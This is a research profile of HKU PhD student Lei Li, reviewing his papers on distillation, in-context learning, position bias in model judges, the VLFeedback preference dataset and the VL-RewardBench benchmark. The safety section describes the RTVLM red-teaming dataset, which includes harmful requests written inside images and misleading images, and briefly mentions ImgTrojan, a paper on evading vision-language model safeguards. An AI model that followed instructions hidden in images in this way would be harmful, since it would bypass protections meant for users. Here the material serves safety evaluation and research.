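# Lei Li of the University of Hong Kong and his work on aligning and evaluating vision-language models

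## Education and early research, 2016 to mid-2023

Lei Li is a PhD student in the natural language processing group at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), supervised by Lingpeng Kong and Qi Liu. Li works mainly on vision-language models, which take text and images (often video too) as input and answer in text. Two of Li's projects deal directly with AI alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. VLFeedback is a dataset for training vision-language models on another model's ratings, and VL-RewardBench tests the models that give such ratings.

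Li's early work includes a paper on a systematic fault in judge models, which developers use to grade other models' answers. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers now leave much of the training and grading of models to other models. The data is often preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question with the better one marked. Developers can train a model on these pairs directly, or use them to train a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. A judge model is an ordinary language or vision-language model prompted to evaluate answers in words, either by scoring them or by picking the better of two. A systematic fault in a judge distorts every comparison that relies on it and can pass into any model that learns from its judgments.

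### Identification and education

Many researchers are called Lei Li, and the computer science bibliography dblp distinguishes them by number, currently up to 0051. The Lei Li of HKU is *Lei Li 0039*, with Peking University listed as a former affiliation. He also studied at Xidian University, so he could be confused with *Lei Li 0031*, an engineer there. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) has two authors named Lei Li. The subject of this report is in second place on the author list, with Peking University as his affiliation, and the other is near the end, from Carnegie Mellon University.

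The ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in natural language processing, is a poor guide to Li's output. Its author page for *Lei Li* lists nothing from before 2024 and omits the paper on unfair judges, which appeared at the ACL conference that year. It does include a 2025 benchmark on long computer code that appears neither on dblp nor on Li's home page. The home page lists only selected work, so its omission is weak evidence that the benchmark isn't his. But the benchmark has no other authors in common with Li's other listed papers, and a namesake may well have written it.

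Li studied software engineering at Xidian University from 2016 to 2020 and ranked first of 448 students, according to Li's CV. dblp lists five conference papers from 2019, when Li was still an undergraduate, on generating essays, puns, reader comments and stories from pictures. Li wrote four of them with Xu Sun of Peking University, who then advised Li's master's degree there from 2020 to 2023. Li's home page lists that degree as computer science, while the CV lists it as computational linguistics. *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Li and Sun, 2022) lists Li's affiliation as a computational linguistics laboratory in the School of Computer Science, which may explain the difference.

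Li interned at WeChat AI, a research group of the Chinese company Tencent, from April 2020 to November 2021, with Yankai Lin and Peng Li as mentors. This internship appears only on Li's home page. From July 2022 to June 2023, Li interned at Shanghai AI Laboratory under Jingjing Xu.

### Smaller models, and what happens inside a prompt

The WeChat research was largely about making language models smaller and faster. One common method is knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Training minimises a weighted sum of the student's error on the correct label and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the label because they also show which wrong answers are nearly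 right.

In knowledge distillation, engineers usually fix the teacher model, the training examples and the weights of the training objectives in advance. In *Dynamic Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) varied all three with the student model's uncertainty. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the student's predicted probabilities, which is high when probability is spread evenly across the possible answers.

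Their most striking finding is that a better teacher can produce a worse student. They distilled a 6-layer student from each of two versions of the language model BERT on three tasks. The 24-layer teacher averaged 74.4 points and the 12-layer teacher 70.4, but the larger teacher's students averaged 63.1 and the smaller one's 63.7. A student with no teacher averaged 63.0. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger teacher is more confident, so its probabilities carry less information about plausible wrong answers, and that a small student may lack the capacity to imitate it. They then used the small teacher for the examples on which the student was most uncertain and the large one for the rest, and the average rose to 65.3. The gap between the two teachers' students is small for an average of three runs, so the gain from mixing teachers is the firmer result. That gain came from only two of the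 tasks, since on film reviews the student scored 86.3 both with mixed teachers and with none.

The team enlarged its training sets twentyfold with machine-generated variants, then queried the teacher only on the tenth of examples that left the student most uncertain. This cut computation per example from 24.9 to 4.65 billion operations and lowered the average score from 78.0 to 77.7. Choosing a tenth at random gave an average of 76.5. On the original datasets, with half the examples kept, random choice did about as well as choice by uncertainty, so the method seems useful only when data are plentiful and computation is limited. Other researchers used it as a point of comparison, for instance in *Improved Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Selection* (2023).

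By 2023 Li had also begun studying how large language models work. A user can teach such a model a task by placing a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Dong and colleagues describe the mechanism of this in-context learning as still unclear. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) offered a partial explanation for classification tasks. For example, a prompt might contain two film reviews, one followed by "Positive" and the other by "Negative", and then a new review. In the layers near the input, each label word gathers information from the text before it. In the deeper layers, the model uses those label words to classify the new review.

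To test the idea, the researchers cut the label words off from the preceding text. This changed the model's answers sharply in the first five layers, but doing it in the last five, or cutting off random other words instead, had little effect. In the deep layers, the model's attention to each label word also predicted its answer well, with a score near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

Wang and colleagues also used the finding to make the models more accurate and faster. Learning a separate weight for each label word raised average accuracy on four tasks from 51.9% to 68.6%, though the method needs four extra labelled examples per class, and most of the gain came from the two tasks on sentiment and emotion. Storing the internal states of the label words and the formatting, instead of the full examples, made the models 1.8 times faster on average. GPT-J lost about one point of accuracy and GPT2-XL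 lost almost seven, so the paper's description of the loss as minimal is fair only for GPT-J. The account may not hold for bigger models or free-form answers, because GPT-J, the larger of the two, has 6 billion parameters and every task was classification. The paper won the award for best long paper at EMNLP 2023, a major conference in the field. Li is second author, after Lean Wang.

### Position bias in model judges

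Li was also second author, after Peiyi Wang, of another paper from May 2023, which leads more directly to his later research. Researchers then often compared chatbots by showing GPT-4 a question and two answers and asking which answer was better, a method from the team behind the open model Vicuna. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) showed that the result depends heavily on which answer comes first, an effect called position bias.

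The test used the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, with answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B. Wang, Li and their co-authors had a judge model compare each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. With ChatGPT as the judge, choosing the order could make Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions. They also labelled each pair by hand as a win, tie or loss, so they could check the judge's verdicts for agreement with human ones as well as for consistency.

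They proposed three corrections:

- **Multiple evidence calibration.** The judge writes its reasons before it gives a score, and does so several times over. A model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after a score cannot influence it. Three samples worked best. Very low randomness in the sampling made the samples too alike to help, and very high randomness made them poor.
- **Balanced position calibration.** The judge sees the answers in both orders, and the final score is the average.
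- **Human-in-the-loop calibration.** The six verdicts from the steps above (three samples in each order) will sometimes disagree. The authors measured the disagreement as an entropy and sent the most divided questions to people.

The table shows how ChatGPT performed as a judge under two kinds of prompt. Kappa measures agreement with the human labels beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance. The conflict rate is the share of questions on which the verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

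| Prompt | Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | No correction | 44.4% | 0.06 | 82.5% |
| Score each answer | Multiple evidence | 53.2% | 0.24 | 35.0% |
| Score each answer | Multiple evidence and both orders | 58.7% | 0.31 | not applicable |
| Name the better answer | No correction | 50.2% | 0.18 | 50.0% |
| Name the better answer | Multiple evidence | 54.8% | 0.27 | 42.5% |
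| Name the better answer | Multiple evidence and both orders | 60.3% | 0.35 | not applicable |

Without correction, ChatGPT's scores gave almost no indication of which answer people thought better. Asking for reasons first removed more than half of the conflicts under the scoring prompt but few under the other prompt. Averaging over both orders necessarily removes the remaining conflicts but does not ensure that the judgments are right, and the corrected ChatGPT still disagreed with the human labels on about four questions in ten. GPT-4 did much better than ChatGPT on common sense, coding and mathematics.

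When people labelled the 20% of questions with the most divided verdicts, ChatGPT's overall accuracy came close to that of an average human annotator, and the cost fell from $30 to $18.30. That estimate assumes three minutes per question at roughly the American minimum wage. Choosing questions by the disagreement across both orders worked better than choosing at random or by the disagreement within one order, so swapping the order helps identify hard questions as well as expose the bias. The evidence covers only 80 questions and one pair of models, so it shows that the bias exists and can be large, but does not establish its size for other judges.

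Later research found problems besides answer order. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, examined ratings of text summaries. Their judge models gave higher ratings to text that was more predictable to a language model, a bias that showing answers in both orders does not correct. The models also used the rating scale unevenly and rated the same text differently on repeated tries, and their score for one quality influenced their score for the next.

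*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a work on using models to check other models' answers, still cites the paper on position bias three years later. Li's home page labels the position bias paper a "Most Influential Paper". The label comes from Paper Digest, a private website whose *Most Influential ACL 2024 Paper* (2026) ranks it third for that conference.

### M³IT and the move to vision

Li was already publishing with both future supervisors, Kong and Qi Liu, before starting the PhD in Hong Kong in September 2023. Liu co-wrote the May preprint on unfair judges, and both Kong and Liu co-wrote another May paper, on whether language models understand physical concepts. *M³IT* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2023) followed in June, also co-written with Kong and Liu, and lists HKU as Li's affiliation.

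M³IT (Multi-Modal, Multilingual Instruction Tuning) is a dataset for instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks, each with a written instruction, so that it learns to follow instructions for new tasks. Open vision-language models lacked good data for this. The largest comparable collection, InstructBLIP, adapted 28 tasks and had about 1.6 million examples. M³IT put 40 existing datasets into one format, with 2,429,264 examples and 400 instructions. The tasks include captioning, classification, questions about pictures (some requiring outside knowledge), reasoning, storytelling and video tasks, and several of the datasets are in Chinese.

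Eight of the authors, all graduate students, annotated the data. They read the paper behind each dataset and wrote ten instructions for the dataset. They then converted the data to a common format and made two substantive changes. If a question concerned one region of an image, they drew a red rectangle on the image, because coordinates in the text would become inaccurate when a model resized it. They also had ChatGPT rewrite short answers as full sentences, because one- or two-word answers can teach a model to reply curtly. A different annotator then checked ten examples from each part of each dataset. Fewer than 3% of those examples had bad rewrites, and the team filtered such cases with simple rules.

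Finally, the team machine-translated the evaluation portions of seven datasets into 100 languages. They had no native speakers to check the output, so they kept the 80 languages in which the translation system scored above a set threshold on a standard test.

About 1.59 million of M³IT's examples are for training, and over a third of those come from a single captioning dataset, MS COCO. The translated material adds 424,000 examples, all for evaluation, so outside the Chinese sets, the "multilingual" in the name applies only to the evaluation data.

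To show that the data worked, Li and colleagues trained a model called Ying-VLM, which joins the image encoder of an earlier model, BLIP-2, to a 13-billion-parameter language model. On ViQuAE, a set of knowledge questions held out of training, Ying-VLM scored 29.6 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. MiniGPT-4 scored 24.4 and InstructBLIP 7.3. Ying-VLM also beat both on Chinese tasks after training only on English. ROUGE-L probably favors Ying-VLM, though, because InstructBLIP tends to answer briefly and the reference answers are full sentences like those Ying-VLM trained on. Results kept improving as the team added tasks, up to the 27 it used for training, and four instructions per task were enough.

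Since word overlap is a crude measure, the team also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 300 questions. GPT-4 received the question and a reference answer, but not the images. Following the method from the paper on position bias, the team sampled three judgments with the answers in each order and averaged the six scores. Ying-VLM won 167 of the 300 comparisons with MiniGPT-4 and 65.5% of those with InstructBLIP. The judging cost about $41.

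## Training vision-language models on AI feedback, 2023 to 2024

M³IT could be used to train a model to follow instructions about images, but it did not include labels for which of two answers was better. Such comparisons were scarce for images when Li started the PhD. Of the two main human-labelled sets from 2023, LLaVA-RLHF had 10,000 examples, at about $0.50 each, and RLHF-V had 1,400. Both covered only hallucination (statements that the image does not support), not whether an answer was useful or safe.

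Li turned to AI feedback, meaning ratings from a model. Other researchers had already trained text-only models this way. In December 2023, *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to vision-language models, using ratings from GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model. Zhihui Xie, also of HKU, was co-first author. Silkie is also the name of the model the team trained on the dataset of ratings. The team then added safety data and presented the final version of the work, *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), at the EMNLP conference.

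### Building the dataset

The team collected 82,385 instructions, mostly questions about images, from ten existing datasets. Just over half came from LLaVA and SVIT, whose makers had generated them by giving text descriptions of images to ChatGPT or GPT-4. Others were about documents and logos or medical images, or contained misleading premises. M³IT supplied only 687. The first version had 80,258 instructions, and the difference is exactly the number of safety instructions, 2,127.

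For each instruction, the team drew at least four models at random from a pool of 12 and had each write an answer. The pool included GPT-4V itself and 11 open models. GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and the answers, and rated each answer from 1 to 5, with reasons, on three aspects:

- **Helpfulness:** whether the answer addresses the request and helps the user understand the image.
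- **Visual faithfulness:** whether the answer agrees with the image.
- **Ethical considerations:** whether the answer is safe, fair, respectful of privacy and free of harmful content.

To get preference pairs, the team averaged the three ratings, compared every two answers to the same instruction and dropped ties. The ratings in this example are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Faithfulness | Ethics | Average |
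|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.67 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.33 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 |

Four answers allow six comparisons, but A and B tie, which leaves five pairs: A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, and C over D. With six pairs per instruction, the dataset would have about 494,000 pairs. It has 399,400, or about 4.8 per instruction, so ties probably removed around a fifth of the possible pairs.

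Averaging the ratings loses information. In the example, A is more helpful and B is more faithful, but no pair shows this. Most answers in the dataset scored high on ethics, so the ethics rating seldom changes the order, and when it matters, the other two ratings can outweigh it. An answer that complies with a harmful request might get 5 for helpfulness, 5 for faithfulness and 1 for ethics, an average of 3.67. It would then rank above a refusal that got 2, 3 and 5, an average of 3.33. Li and colleagues accept that averaging may not be the best way to combine the ratings.

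### Direct preference optimization

The team used the pairs to train Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers had usually trained a reward model first, then used reinforcement learning to raise the main model's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model.

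DPO relies on a mathematical result. For any reward, there is a formula for the model that best balances reward against the drift penalty. Rearranging the formula gives the reward $r$ for an answer $y$ in terms of two probabilities, $p^*(y)$ from that best model and $p_0(y)$ from the original one:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log p^*(y)-\log p_0(y)\big]+c(x)$$

The last term, $c(x)$, depends only on the prompt $x$, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. That leaves a loss that needs only the pairs and two copies of the model:

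$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w-g_l)\big)\big],\qquad g_w=\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)},\quad g_l=\log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}$$

- $y_w$ is the preferred answer to a prompt and its image, and $y_l$ is the rejected one.
- $p$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $p_0$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The logarithm of their ratio, $g_w$ or $g_l$, is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
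- $\beta$ is the weight of the drift penalty. A larger value keeps the model closer to the original.
- $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that $y_w$ is the better answer.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset $D$. The minus sign makes a lower loss better.

At the start of training the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. The formula uses only the order of the two answers, so a small gap in GPT-4V's ratings counts as much as a large one.

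### How reliable and how cheap GPT-4V was

The team checked GPT-4V's ratings against those of human volunteers, since all of this work depends on them. On 200 random comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. On 200 comparisons from the safety data, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. The first version reported 83.1% agreement between GPT-4V and people, but from only 100 comparisons. Even with 200, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

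Matching the human agreement rate does not show that GPT-4V judges as well as a person, because some of its disagreements with people were plain errors about the picture rather than differences of taste. One question asked whether there was an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. All the annotators agreed that there was, but GPT-4V gave full marks for faithfulness to the answer that said there wasn't. It also gave both that answer and the contradictory one 5 out of 5 for helpfulness.

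The ratings also show signs of more systematic faults. Helpfulness and faithfulness ratings had similar distributions, and Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness ratings influenced the faithfulness ratings, much as Stureborg and colleagues found with judges of text. GPT-4V's own answers averaged 4.70, while the best open model's averaged 3.95. GPT-4V was the stronger model, but the team acknowledges that it may also have favoured its own style and tendency to give detail. To save money, the team put all the answers to an instruction into one prompt, which could introduce position bias. They cite Li's earlier paper on that bias but don't mention swapping the order of the answers. Li later tested judges of this kind directly in VL-RewardBench.

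It is hard to explain why the open model LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from second place, with an average of 3.98, to tenth, with 3.06, between the two versions. If the team sampled the models about evenly, there were too few safety instructions to cause the drop, even if LLaVA-1.5-13B had answered all of them and received the lowest rating every time.

Each rating of one answer on one aspect cost about $0.0003, so an instruction with four answers and three aspects cost about $0.004, and the whole dataset cost roughly $330. Li and colleagues put this at about 1/45 of the cost of human annotation, but their table gives $0.50 per example for LLaVA-RLHF, which implies 1/125.

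In some fields, answers can be checked directly instead of rated by a judge. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which appeared in the same month as Silkie with Peiyi Wang as first author and Li as second, trained a reward model to score each step of a mathematical solution. To label a step without human help, the researchers had a language model finish the solution eight times from that point and counted the step as good if any attempt reached the known answer. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%. With a reward model that scored only whole solutions, accuracy reached 81.8%.

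### What Silkie gained

Li and colleagues compared Silkie with the original Qwen-VL-Chat and with versions of it trained in other ways. MME uses yes-or-no questions and scores perception, such as recognising objects and reading text, separately from cognition, such as arithmetic and translation. MMHal-Bench measures hallucination with 96 questions, and higher scores are better. MM-Vet tests a mix of skills, MathVista tests mathematics with images, and MMMU has college-level questions.

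| Training | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen-VL-Chat) | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 3.30 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| DPO, longest answer preferred | 1333.5 | 343.6 | 2.73 | 46.8 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer preferred | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 2.76 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
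| DPO on GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |

Silkie beat the original model on all six measures. The gain on hallucination is small for a test of 96 questions, but Silkie's answers were also longer (27.3 words on average against 22.3), and longer answers usually contain more hallucinations. On MME, Silkie improved most clearly at reading text, understanding artworks, translation and reasoning about code, and less at recognising colours and positions.

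Training the model to imitate GPT-4V's answers, without any ratings, did better than Silkie on three of the six tests, including the one for hallucination, but made the model worse at cognition, MathVista and MMMU. The argument for using ratings is therefore that they improved every score a little, even though imitation did better on hallucination.

The ratings seem to reflect more than a preference for long answers or for GPT-4V, since the two simple preference rules in the table did far worse overall. However, always preferring GPT-4V's answer gave a perception score of 1460.9 in the first version of the paper, above the original model's, and 1210.0 in the second, far below it. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to detailed answers where the test required a yes or no. Silkie's own scores did not change between versions.

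The data also helped two models from another family, LLaVA-Next. Hallucination scores improved from 2.98 to 3.31 for one and from 2.67 to 2.97 for the other, though both models' MMMU scores fell slightly. The authors report gains on five of six benchmarks, which is correct for one model, but the other improved on four and stayed level on a fifth.

### AI labels against human labels

To compare AI and human labels, the team trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the 1,400 human-labelled examples of RLHF-V, and separately on 1,400 VLFeedback prompts, each with its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. Training on the AI-labelled data improved MME perception and MM-Vet scores but left cognition and hallucination about the same. Training on the human-labelled data reduced hallucination, as the dataset's makers intended, but lowered cognition and MM-Vet scores.

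Li and colleagues conclude that AI labels bring broader improvement than human ones. The experiment does not fully establish this, because the two datasets differ in their questions and answers as well as in who labelled them. A cleaner test would have had people label the same VLFeedback pairs. Li and colleagues themselves attribute the narrow effect of RLHF-V to the narrow scope of its data. The choice of labeller still affects scope, since broad coverage is much cheaper when a model does the labelling.

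Another of their experiments suggests that the quantity of data matters a great deal. Silkie scored 45.1 on MM-Vet with a fifth of VLFeedback, no better than the original model's 45.7, and 49.9 with all of it. Below a fifth, adding data made almost no difference. This seems inconsistent with the gains from 1,400 prompts, which are under 2% of the dataset. That smaller experiment used only the best and worst answers to each prompt, which may have helped by giving the model clearer contrasts.

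One limitation the paper acknowledges is that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers and pass that preference on to models trained on its feedback. The paper also suggests trying other models as annotators and testing on more benchmarks.

### Safety

The main limitation of the 2023 version was that it had almost no data on safety. The team filled the gap with RTVLM, a dataset for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Mukai Li, Lei Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*, had released it in January 2024. The preprint had ten subtasks and 5,200 examples, and the version published at ACL that year has twelve subtasks. They cover four aspects:

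- **Faithfulness:** whether misleading text or images lead the model to a wrong answer. One question asks for the singer Ed Sheeran's citizenship next to a picture of the American flag.
- **Privacy:** whether the model withholds personal information about private individuals.
- **Safety:** whether it declines to read CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), to answer sensitive questions about politics and race, or to follow harmful requests written inside an image.
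- **Fairness:** whether it treats people of different races and genders alike, for example when asked to write a résumé for the person in a photo.

GPT-4V scored the answers out of 10. Its own answers averaged 7.92. Ten open models did worse, and the best of those in the main results scored 6.55. Most handled misleading text well but not misleading images. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, for instance, scored 8.65 on misleading text and 5.27 on misleading images.

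The authors also had people score a sample. GPT-4V's scores mostly fell in the same half of the scale as the human scores, but the human scores put GPT-4V 0.83 points ahead of the best open model, while its own scores put it 1.50 points ahead.

When the VLFeedback team trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the full dataset, its safety scores hardly changed. The team attributed this to the small share of safety examples, 2.6% of the instructions, and trained a separate model on those examples alone. That model's average on RTVLM's four safety tasks rose from 5.71 to 7.19, and its score for resisting harmful requests in images rose from 2.14 to 5.31. Its perception score on the MME benchmark also rose slightly, from 1439.1 to 1450.9.

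This makes two models, one with better general abilities and one with better safety, although the paper's abstract attributes both improvements to Silkie. The safety test was also favourable, because its questions, though different from the training questions, came from the same four tasks, and GPT-4V both labelled the training data and scored the test. The experiment shows that a model can learn to handle these kinds of request from about 2,000 examples, but not how it would handle new kinds of attack or whether it would start refusing harmless requests.

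Li's ACL Anthology author page also lists *ImgTrojan* (2025), a paper Li co-wrote on how attackers can get around the safeguards of vision-language models.

### Later use and criticism

Researchers were still using VLFeedback in 2025 and 2026, mostly as a source of data. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on VLFeedback data with DPO to test a way of choosing the most useful preference pairs. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes VLFeedback as one of the datasets built after the early human-labelled ones to cut annotation costs.

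The most direct criticism is that models trained on VLFeedback may not learn to use the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Zichao Li, Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the dataset, and it picked the preferred answer in 87.1% of held-out pairs. Another model, trained and tested without images, still reached 85.4%. The wording of the answers is therefore almost enough to predict which one GPT-4V rated higher.

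Length explains only part of this. The preferred answer was the longer one in 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, and accuracy without images stayed high after the researchers balanced the lengths. Differences in quality between the models that wrote the answers may be another cause. GPT-4V's answers scored 4.70 on average and the weakest model's 2.35, so a reward model could do well just by recognising the style of the stronger models.

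Such shortcuts fail on data from elsewhere. The VLFeedback reward model lost 18.1 points of accuracy when Zichao Li and colleagues tested it on RLHF-V. VLFeedback still transferred relatively well compared with POVID, a dataset whose bad answers were made by inserting hallucinations into good ones. A reward model trained on POVID scored 100% on the same kind of data but as little as 47.8% on another dataset, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then gave more weight in training to pairs that a text-only model gets wrong, which raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5% across the three datasets. They tested only reward models, so their results do not show that Silkie relies on the same shortcuts, although it learned from the same kind of pairs.

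Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) similarly complain in *VaPR* that differences in style and length add noise to AI-made preference data in general. They had a language model insert specific errors into good answers while keeping the length and style, so that a model in training has to learn from the errors themselves.

Others have kept VLFeedback but filtered it. *Learning What Matters* (2026) combined it with six other datasets into a pool of about 414,200 preference examples, then used several models to check them and kept about 321,000. The paper treats the four datasets with human labels or human checks as more reliable than the three that rely on AI feedback, including VLFeedback.

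## Testing the models that judge, 2024 to 2026

VLFeedback was only as reliable as its judge, GPT-4V, and by late 2024 many other researchers also relied on vision-language models as judges. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests how good such judges are by having them pick the better answer in each of 1,250 preference pairs about images. The paper was a Highlight at CVPR 2025, a leading computer vision conference, according to the project page, *VLRewardBench* (2025).

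Some earlier tests of these judges treated another model's preferences as the correct answers, so they inherited that model's biases. Others used standard academic tasks such as captioning, which Li and colleagues thought too simple to tell strong models apart.

One question in the new benchmark is how many sinks and mirrors a public restroom has. The correct answer is three of each, but the wrong answer gives two sinks and four mirrors and adds remarks about sensor taps and hand dryers. Qwen2-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-90B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all preferred the wrong answer, and Claude praised its additional details.

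### Construction

The team started with pairs from five existing datasets. For general questions, it took 681 human-checked pairs from VLFeedback and 6,484 from WildVision, an online demo where users compare models' answers. For hallucination, it took all of POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, whose labels come from open models.

To find hard pairs of answers, the team used four small models as judges: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Each model judged each pair three times, with the answers in random order, and the team took the majority verdict. They kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong. Li and colleagues reasoned that a pair several different models get wrong probably exposes a general limitation rather than a quirk of one model. They also expected a test built from the failures of the best current models to go out of date quickly.

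A pair that every model gets wrong may be mislabeled, so three of the authors, all graduate students, checked the pairs, spending about 65 seconds on each, and two more reviewed the results. They discarded a pair if its label was wrong, both answers were wrong, the answers differed only in style, the image was poor, or judging it required specialist knowledge. Only 932 pairs remained, about a quarter, so most of the pairs that every model got wrong were unsuitable.

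The other 318 pairs test reasoning, and the team chose them without using the four small models. It took questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level problems, and MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers. The team paired only answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%, which gave 1,204 pairs. GPT-4o then drafted a label for each pair, and people checked the drafts against the known solutions.

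The annotators agreed with each other at a mean kappa of 0.70, which statisticians usually call substantial agreement. In the main tests, each judge evaluated every pair five times with the answers in random order, and the majority verdict counted. The random order guards against position bias, the subject of Li's 2023 paper.

### Results for the models of 2024

The team tested 16 models. The table shows half of them, with accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 50.

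| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.8 | 59.6 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 34.5 | 58.2 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
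| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 28.3 | 33.9 |

Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, so the 749 hallucination pairs dominate it. Li and colleagues recommend the macro average because it gives the three groups equal weight. GPT-4o's macro average is (49.1 + 67.6 + 70.5) / 3 = 62.4.

The abstract of the CVPR 2025 version of *VL-RewardBench* gives GPT-4o's overall accuracy as 65.4%, while the paper's table gives 65.8%. Weighting the three group scores by the number of pairs in each group gives 65.6%. The difference is only a few pairs and does not affect the ranking.

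Qwen2-VL-72B scored 39.5%, much worse than random guessing, though the abstract lists it among open models that struggle to beat guessing. The low score is probably due to how the team selected the pairs. A judge that shares the small models' habits, such as favoring extra detail, will tend to make the same mistakes they did. Qwen2-VL-7B is an extreme case because it helped to choose the pairs on which the team then scored it, so its 19.1% on hallucination is weak evidence of how well it judges in general.

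In the paper's control experiment, the team drew pairs at random from the same five datasets. Both Gemini models judged more than 95% of these pairs correctly, and Qwen2-VL-7B judged 66% to 69% correctly. On the filtered pairs, averaged across the general and hallucination groups, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 61.6% and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 25.3%. The filter made the test better at separating strong models, widening the gap between the two Gemini models from under one point to 7.9. But the filtered pairs are hard cases, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's 61.6% score does not mean that it would mislabel four pairs in ten in an ordinary dataset.

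### Perception and reasoning

Li and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of these judges is visual perception rather than reasoning. Of the 895 rejected answers whose mistakes annotators had classified, 531 were wrong about whether something was in the picture, and 184 misidentified something, such as text or a scene. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the first kind, and Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of the second. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%.

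The design of the benchmark weakens this conclusion, although the paper does not discuss the problem. The perception pairs were selected because four models failed on them, while the reasoning pairs did not go through that filter, so the higher error rates on perception are partly a result of the selection. The 41.8% error rate on reasoning is also not much better than guessing, so it hardly shows that reasoning is a strength. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best judge in the table, did better on hallucination than on reasoning. A fairer comparison would filter both kinds of pair the same way, or filter neither.

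The finding about model size has a similar problem, because the filter used small models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, which left larger models more room to improve on the filtered pairs. Moving from that version to the 72-billion-parameter one cut counting errors from 74.1% to 55.9%, while larger models reduced reasoning errors by only 6.0 points on average.

### Repeated voting and critic training

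The team also tested two ways of improving a judge, one of which was to ask it the same question several times and take the majority verdict. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed. Going from one vote to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6.

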